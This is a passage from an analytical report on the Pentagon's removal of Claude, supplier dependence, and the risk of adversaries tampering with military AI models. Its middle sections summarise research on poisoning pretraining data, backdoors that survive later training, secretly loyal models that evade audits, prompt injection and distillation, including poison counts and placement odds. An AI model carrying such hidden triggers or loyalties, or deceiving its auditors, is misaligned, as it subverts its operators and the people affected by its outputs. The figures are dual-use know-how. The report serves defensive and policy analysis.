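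Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she inferred that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that honestly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

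The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in that case. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This point about dependence is sound, because a commander who needs a model and can't use it has the same problem whatever the company's motive. But it doesn't follow that a blacklist is the right remedy, since a second supplier would reduce the same risk without removing the first one.

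The ruling could also make suppliers less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a warning a buyer should want. A company that has seen Anthropic's treatment may keep similar doubts to itself. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about how the technology might go wrong. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, expects more uncertainty for technology firms that want to work with the military. No study yet shows whether companies have become less willing to bid or to speak up.

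Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). They had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). In the California case, the government's appeal against an earlier injunction is on hold.

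The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now, but other agencies may use the model. After Lin first blocked the ban in March, the administration removed its labels from Anthropic and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

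### The cost of leaving

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported him as saying that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven, the military's main targeting system, had changed models within about four months of the removal order.

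The 180 days had run out in early September, so the Pentagon missed its own deadline, though perhaps by only a few weeks. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. It could be a share of programs, users or computing, and the remaining tenth may have included the hardest cases. Michael had also written the case against Anthropic and then overseen the change, so he had reason to describe it as a success. No independent count is public, nor are figures for the money or staff time the change required.

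Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which might have fallen behind its competitors. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The users may have been comparing new models with an older Claude, so their preference may not apply to Anthropic's best model, but it suggests that the change did not leave them with an obviously worse tool.

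Civilian agencies dropped Claude far more quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at about the same time, and the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. On March 2, three days after the ban, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that the department had no complete list of the work that relied on Claude.

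An office that can drop a tool in a day probably does not strictly depend on it. But agencies had orders to stop at once, and nobody appears to have measured how much work they delayed or did badly as a result. Contractors had more trouble. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had thrown "workflows" into "disarray" and that some members would have to redesign products to keep their Pentagon contracts. These groups supported Anthropic and had reason to emphasise the disruption. At least one contractor replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

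### Resilience over months, fragility over days

The replacement of Claude can reasonably count as evidence of resilience. The Pentagon gave up its only frontier model on classified networks and had another in Maven within months, in a year when it fought a war. No public report describes an operation that failed because of the change. Keohane and Nye define vulnerability by the harm that remains after a state has adjusted, and in this case that harm seems to have been small.

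Leading in AI made this easier. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other vendors, and the main ones were American. He could also threaten to compel Anthropic to keep supplying the military, which an allied government cannot do to a company in another country. Foreign users of Mythos and Fable had no such leverage when the June export order cut them off. A domestic supplier can still resist its government, as Anthropic did in court, but Anthropic was not trying to withdraw Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model.

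The same timetable would have been a much bigger problem during the 38-day campaign in Iran. Suppose the military had lost Claude without warning on the first day and had needed 120 days to install another model. It would have fought the whole campaign without a language model, relying on Maven's computer vision and its staff. If a second model had already been on the network and had needed ten more days of testing, it would have been available for the last 28 days. Both delays are invented, but even if replacing Claude had taken half the time that Maven may have needed, the new model would have come too late for the campaign.

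In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth's announcement had required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which suggests that the department could not easily have done without Claude.

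The two readings concern different kinds of loss, so they conflict less than they appear to. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace a model when it sets the date and can keep the old one running in the meantime. No public account describes Maven's users going without a language model between Claude and its successors, so that replacement doesn't show what would happen if the old model disappeared first.

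The court record suggests that a developer is unlikely to be able to cause such a sudden loss when its model runs on a classified network. Anthropic could have withheld new versions or gone to court over the contract, but the Pentagon would have had time to respond to either. The government itself could have ended the military's use of Claude faster. Trump's order told agencies to stop using Claude immediately, and if he had not made an exception for the Pentagon, American forces would have had to give it up the day before they began bombing Iran.

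## Whether an adversary can tamper with a state's models

By the end of the dispute over Claude, Pentagon lawyers feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to poison an American model than its maker does, and could try at several points.

| Point of attack | Access an attacker needs | What the attacker gains | How the defender might notice |
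|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to publish text that developers collect | A chance of planting a bias or backdoor in every copy of the model | Filtering the data, scanning the finished model |
| Developer's staff and systems | A recruited employee, or a break-in to the training systems | Close control over the hidden behaviour | Records of every change, a second reviewer, checks on training data |
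| Stored weights | Permission to read the file, or to change it | A private copy to study, or an altered model in service | Watching for large transfers, comparing file fingerprints |
| Documents the model reads in use | A way to put text in front of the model | Influence over one task, or several if the model keeps notes | Logs of the model's actions, checking answers against sources |

The access that is easiest to get gives an attacker the least control. Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker who does so can't choose which model will be trained on it. An employee who works on training can make that choice, but an intelligence service first has to recruit one.

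### Planting text on the web

Developers take much of a model's training text from the public web, far more than people can check. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as a thousandth. That made the largest models look safest, because a thousandth of their training text is more than an attacker could plausibly write.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the assumption was wrong. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary writing, a trigger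 phrase and then gibberish. A backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

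An attacker would still have to get the documents into the data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of doing this through comments on other people's websites. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had a comment section, 71.9 percent of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor writing. At these rates, an attempt would succeed on about 0.13 percent of pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes that feasible. The researchers found by the same method that online advertisements would not work, because their text rarely reaches the data.

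The gibberish backdoor would be of limited use for military sabotage. An officer who asked for a list of targets and received nonsense would notice at once, so the attack would only cause an outage until engineers found the trigger and filtered it out. A saboteur would rather have the model leave one type of missile launcher off every list. To do that, the model would have to recognise a particular situation and give a wrong answer that looked right. Souly and colleagues did not try to create a backdoor this complex, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers add before release.

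A slanted opinion may be easier to plant than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models adopted the preference without any trigger. A ministry that asked such a model to compare two aircraft might never suspect the bias. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the slanted claims.

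### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The classic experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to behave helpfully in tests but harmfully when given a cue, such as a particular year in the model's instructions, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But the researchers planted it by fine-tuning the models directly, which an outsider who can only post on the web cannot do.

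*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) closed much of that gap. The researchers poisoned only the web text, trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One version of the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to send anything to activate the backdoor.

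The backdoor survived. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts per request on 92.7 percent of the test requests, while the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so they would have passed the usual acceptance test.

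These figures come from training text that was 0.1 percent poison, or roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. At the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million web pages to plant that many. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the agent obeyed on 1.4 percent of requests in a single training run. That rate is low, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

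The malicious command would also fail on an isolated military network, because the agent could not reach the attacker's server. The attempt might show up in the logs. To do harm on such a network, the backdoor would have to corrupt the model's own work. Hu and colleagues did not test backdoors that adapt to the model's task, and they list this as an open question.

Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to tampering is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that bigger models were more vulnerable in their experiments. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for slanted opinions. Instruction training left about 40 percent of the effect in their smallest model, but less than 15 percent in one about ten times larger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences disabled a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. All these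 models were far smaller than the ones the Pentagon uses, and it would be unsafe to assume either that ordinary training removes tampering from a frontier model or that it doesn't.

### Finding a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't try every phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. Models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models tend to repeat the poisoned data when prompted in a certain way. The scanner collects these fragments and tests each one for signs of a trigger. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the request and makes the answer much more predictable. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

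*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind, and the scanner misses 5 in 41, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12 percent. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence.

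The scanner has limits in the cases where a military would most want to use it. It needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that the buyer can access only through a developer's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it is less reliable when the backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

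Phrases that are close to a backdoor's trigger don't always activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found such phrases for two backdoored models, but none of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour. A scanner that relies on approximate triggers to set off a backdoor would have had little evidence of one in these two models.

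Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found that simple detectors trained on this activity distinguished backdoored from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests, even without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with harmless backdoors that switched models from English to French or German, though the internal features that detected a trigger did not always control the response. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models of up to 24 billion parameters, such backdoors reuse the parts a model needs for ordinary French and German. Removing such a backdoor might therefore also damage useful abilities.

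Monitoring an agent's actions may be more practical than searching its weights. *SilentCall* (2026) examines agents that give the user the same reply whether or not the trigger is present. A log of the agent's actions might reveal the hidden backdoor, but its replies would not. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent is allowed to do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures protect against unauthorised commands better than against bad advice, because an analyst's assistant that omits a launcher has taken no forbidden action.

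### Hidden allegiance

An insider could give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden allegiance to a person or group, which would be more flexible than a backdoor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) warned that AI systems might have secret loyalties and that a few people could use such systems to seize power. The paper treated this separately from systems made openly loyal to an institution's leaders, because officials can see and object to open loyalty.

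An attacker who plants a backdoor decides in advance what will trigger it and what the model will do, whereas a model with a broad secret loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help the actor it favours. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by the range of situations that activate them and by how freely the model can choose its actions. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* says that, in military use, a secretly loyal model might overlook intelligence that incriminated its favoured actor, and a backdoored agent might refuse to carry out a strike.

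In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind by fine-tuning three open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and almost never for other politicians. Otherwise, it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

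The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty from outside, by questioning the models and using an automated auditor. Auditors who didn't know the intended beneficiary found nothing, even when they knew what circumstances activated the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, the best of the five questioning techniques succeeded 17 percent of the time. An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation, but the number of combinations would soon make this impractical.

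Checking the training data worked much better. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, an AI monitor read a random sample of 100 and gave its highest alarm rating to seven, five of which were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned. These are small numbers, but a single poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Only someone who can see the data can use this defence, and a clever insider might tamper with the monitor or write examples that look innocent. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

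The experiment also suggests why outsiders would struggle to plant such behaviour. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply needed fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when to hold back. If other complex behaviour takes as much data, a saboteur who wants a launcher left off every list will need someone inside the company, because 250 web pages will not be enough.

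Researchers can now practise detection on the 56 models released in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). These models have implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, which they don't admit to when asked. A government may be less keen to look for some loyalties than for others. *Conflict of Interest* points out that the American executive branch has strong reason to search for a model's loyalty to its developer or to a foreign state, but little reason to search for loyalty to the executive branch itself.

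### Stolen weights and close imitations

A rival that stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's knowledge and try millions of inputs until it found some that misled the model. It could also measure how each change to an input affected the model's internal activity, which is much faster than guessing. If the thief could only read the file, the American copy would be unchanged and would still pass a fingerprint check.

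Buyers can't easily judge how well the laboratories guard their weights. The Senate bill on insider threats would make large suppliers disclose this, which implies that the Pentagon cannot yet count on knowing. The November breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One platform shows that the customer's computers are a target too, although the public reports concerned data, not model weights.

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens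 (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say some of these firms used unofficial resellers to hide where their requests came from. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The companies had complained about distillation earlier. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Chinese defence institutions have applied distilled models to surveillance, cyber operations and tactical decisions, according to a Royal Australian Air Force learning guide.

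An imitation of a model is less useful than stolen weights for finding the model's weaknesses. It copies the original's answers, but its weights may be quite different, so an input that fools the imitation might not fool the original. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which suggests that Moonshot had reproduced only part of what it tried to copy. However, a rival can test a promising input on the public version of the American model, though the developer might notice.

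Classified networks offer limited protection against this. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that they stop outsiders from querying the military's own copies, but that the Pentagon builds its systems on commercial models that anyone can study. He wants the military to get new models before the public does and to keep training them on fresh data from the field. He aims to preserve the American lead, but the extra training would also make the military's version less like the one a rival had studied. The drawback of early access is that the Pentagon would be using models that few other people had tried.

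### Text that a model reads at work

An attacker who can't alter a model may still be able to write something it will read. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, and they sometimes follow a command hidden in a document. This is called prompt injection. According to the American agencies, MiniMax used it to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

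Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this method because they spend much of their time reading what their opponents have written. An isolated network doesn't help if analysts bring in captured files and intercepted messages. The attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the file, but usually influences only the current task. The damage lasts longer if an agent keeps notes, because a planted instruction could then affect later work while the model's weights still passed every check. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that Microsoft's scanner doesn't examine such notes.

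Planted text can also activate a backdoor, as the rare string did in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Defenders can strip suspicious passages from incoming documents, but a trigger need not look suspicious, and they can't remove one they don't recognise. *SilentCall* cites an earlier experiment in which news headlines published after the model was trained triggered its hidden behaviour. Such a backdoor could stay dormant through every test and activate when newspapers reported the outbreak of a war.

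### Laboratory results and real cases

All the backdoor experiments described here used models poisoned for study. None of these studies documents a backdoor, a planted loyalty or a successful prompt injection in a model that a government was using. The Pentagon's lawyers also reported none from the audit of Anthropic's software.

The documented cases concern commercial products. Distillation is the best supported, since both the companies and the government have described it in detail. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions one case that resembles a loyalty, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is evidence that a widely used model can lean towards a particular person, but not that anyone secretly planted the behaviour.

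The lack of public reports of poisoned models in government systems is weak evidence that those systems are safe. Nobody noticed the backdoor in SolarWinds' software for months, even though experts could read its code once they looked. A government that found a poisoned model on a secret network would probably keep the discovery secret, and a rival that had planted one would have good reason to wait before using it.

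### Whether the leader is more exposed

Adversaries have more reason to corrupt a leading state's models. One backdoor in a model on GenAI.mil could reach more than a million people, and allies and companies would probably use the same model. Souly and colleagues add that larger training sets give attackers more places to plant text, while the number of malicious documents an attack needs stays about the same. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days also leaves little time to check them for backdoors.

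But the leader's companies control the training. They can filter the data, record who changed it and examine the finished model's internals. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that access to the training data matters a lot, because the check that worked required it. A country that downloads a foreign open-weight model can scan the weights, but it usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to trust a developer that answers to another government.

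Copying the leader's models brings a further risk of tampering, to which the follower is more exposed than the leader. The American agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the copies turn out worse. A Chinese firm that trains on Claude's answers is therefore using data that its rival can tamper with. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which models passed on traits through innocent-looking data, so filtering might not remove everything.

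However, the companies control training, and the state benefits only if they use that control well. An American official who receives a finished model from OpenAI or Google may know little more about its training data than a foreign customer does. Insiders are also a greater danger to the leading state, because it has the valuable laboratories.

Both leader and follower have a weakness that a state without AI does not. Whether it would tempt a rival to strike first depends on how confident the rival could be that its sabotage would work. Unlike most software flaws, a backdoor lets the attacker choose when the model fails. The rival could test the backdoor on the public version of the model, but it could not tell whether the military's extra training had weakened the backdoor or whether a filter would catch the trigger. It would also have to assume that using the backdoor once might reveal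 it. A cautious government would hesitate to start a war on that basis, though it might well use the backdoor in a war that had already begun.

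## Whether other models or people can take over when one fails

A military that finds a backdoor in its model, or loses the model for any other reason, needs another model or trained people to take over. The Pentagon took months to replace Claude, and officials hope that buying from several companies will make the next change faster. A fallback of either kind will help only if it still works after the first model fails, and only if someone notices the failure.

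### How one cause can defeat several backups

Suppose an office gives every task to three models, and each model fails on 5 percent of tasks. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together on 1 task in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that a fifth of each model's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a forged report that misleads every model that reads it. That cause alone makes all three fail together on 1 task in 100, which is 80 times as often.

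Engineers who assess nuclear power stations make the same calculation for backup pumps and generators. They call the share of failures with a common cause "beta". The table applies the method to a 38-day campaign with 1,000 tasks a day, roughly the number of targets that Claude helped generate on the first day in Iran.

| Share of each model's failures with a common cause | Tasks on which all three fail | Such failures in 38,000 tasks | Compared with unrelated failures |
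|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 5 | – |
| 1 in 100 | 0.06% | 24 | 5 times as many |
| 1 in 5 | 1.0% | 380 | 80 times as many |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 950 | 200 times as many |

Adding a fourth model would hardly help, because a forged report that caused three models to err would probably cause the fourth to err as well. If all failures were unrelated, adding the fourth would cut joint failures to a twentieth. Choosing models that differ more from one another helps more than adding similar ones. No published study gives beta for frontier models doing military work, but several have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

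### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models, the match rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, and also when both were accurate, even if different companies made them. A military that wants a backup as good as its main model may therefore get one with many of the same faults.

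Some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common. A question may have one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the test will mark both wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for questions that draw models to the same wrong answer. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strong this effect was on each question, then measured the pair's agreement beyond it. Even the least similar pairs still agreed more than chance would predict.

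They also found a way to choose pairs that err more independently. A file compressor shrinks text by storing repeated patterns only once, so two answers that share many patterns take up little extra space when compressed together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, the distance between two answers is:

distance = [*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] ÷ the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

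Two answers that each compress to 1,000 bytes have a distance of 0.2 if they compress to 1,200 bytes together, and 0.9 if they compress to 1,900. After adjusting for the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that the most distant pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict this agreement. The relationship between distance and agreement is modest, and it was statistically clear on only four of the ten individual benchmarks. Still, it suggests that a buyer should test how differently two models behave rather than rely on their having different makers.

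Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than multiple-choice tests are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. That probably overstates the problem, because part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error. Two people who independently give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads will always be wrong by the same amount.

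Separately built models learn from much of the same text and, according to Bengio and colleagues, also seem to process information in similar ways. Training one model on another's answers can make them even more alike, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the trained model may inherit the other's exploitable defects. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on the output of its R1 model, and outside developers have trained open models from five companies on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. If an office kept one of those open models as a backup for Claude, the backup might have some of the same weaknesses.

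### What a second model still catches

Engineers were arguing about backups that share faults long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them.

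Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. Voting could similarly protect a military from a new model that turned out to be an outlier, as Mythos 5 did.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. They had twelve models, many of them small or old, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five from a single model achieved only about a quarter of that gain, so using different models helped. But the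 programs failed together most often on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, and war produces many unusual cases. The best pair of models reached 97 percent, slightly below the 98 percent of the best model alone.

These experiments tested programs that models had written, so they are only a rough guide to how two models would judge a target. The earlier invented figures illustrate how much a second model might help. A model that judges 1,000 targets a day and is wrong on 5 percent of them makes 50 errors. If a second model checks the same targets and a fifth of each model's errors are shared, the two will disagree on about 80 targets. A person who checked only the disagreements would have 18 minutes for each, instead of 86 seconds for every target, and could catch 40 of the 50 errors. The other ten would go unnoticed because both models had given the same wrong answer.

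When the military loses a model through a contract dispute, it matters much less that other models make the same mistakes. A replacement that errs on the same tasks is no worse than the original, as long as it has computers to run on and software to connect it to its users.

### Shared computers and a faulty update

Different models often depend on the same clouds, chips and integrators. For example, all of Maven's language models depend on Palantir. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both the AI chips Google designs for itself and the ones NVIDIA sells to most other developers. A blockade of Taiwan would make destroyed chips much harder to replace, though it would not stop a data centre that was already running.

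Kane and Chaudhry write that security accreditation takes six to eighteen months for a computing facility the Pentagon owns, and more than two years for classified or complex systems. A spare facility would therefore have to be ready before a war began.

Bengio and colleagues warn that when many applications use one model, a fault in it can spread to all of them, and that repairing it disrupts the work that depends on it. The best-known failure of this kind involved ordinary security software. On July 19, 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to the security program on its customers' Windows computers. The file required 21 values but the program supplied only 20, and the computer crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. These were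 less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

Many of the machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97 percent of its Windows installations were working again by July 25. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand.

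Organisations avoided the outage if they used Apple or Linux computers, bought their security software elsewhere, or happened to have their machines switched off during those 78 minutes. Choosing to receive new versions late did not protect customers, because that setting applied to the program and not to the data files it read. Military AI could have the same gap, because a working system relies on instructions and filters that an integrator may change more often than the model. If the military introduces new models in stages but sends those smaller changes to everyone at once, one bad change could still stop work in every office.

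Security experts had warned about such failures two decades earlier. In *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five others compared the world's Windows computers to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They wanted governments to stop relying on one company's operating system. The trade association that published the paper, CCIA, had competitors of Microsoft among its members, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client.

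Critics thought the comparison too simple. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that a single system is easier to set up correctly than several, and that engineers can get much of the benefit of variety by automatically making each copy slightly different. With AI models, an attacker would find it harder to disable three at once than one. But an attacker who needs only one way in could choose the weakest of the three, and the Pentagon's few testers would have three models to check.

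### Whether people notice that a model is wrong

People can't take over from a faulty model until they realise it is faulty. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its record justifies, makes them less likely to notice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, though the advice might be wrong. People with the least familiarity with AI changed their answer after AI advice about 19 percent of the time. The figure was 29 percent among people with some familiarity and 22 percent among the most familiar. If soldiers follow the same pattern, the many GenAI.mil users who have only recently started using AI may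 be the most likely to defer to it.

In a later version of the experiment, future officers followed wrong AI advice less often than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

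The result is encouraging but narrow. The cadets had also been better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds, and the two surveys took place three years apart. An aircraft silhouette is also easier to check than a fluent paragraph from a language model. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the system did not flag it, and a saboteur who wanted a missile launcher left off a target list would rely on such an error.

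Operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, so more suspicion does not always help. Kane and Chaudhry write that the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had learned to trust the system completely and had no way to question it when its assumptions stopped holding. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

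Checking also takes time. American targeting doctrine requires officers to identify a target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, 20 officers could spend 72 seconds on each decision, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 officers working at once.

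### Whether people keep the skills they need

The best-known evidence that people lose skills through using AI comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, less often without AI after it was introduced than before. They found at least one in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

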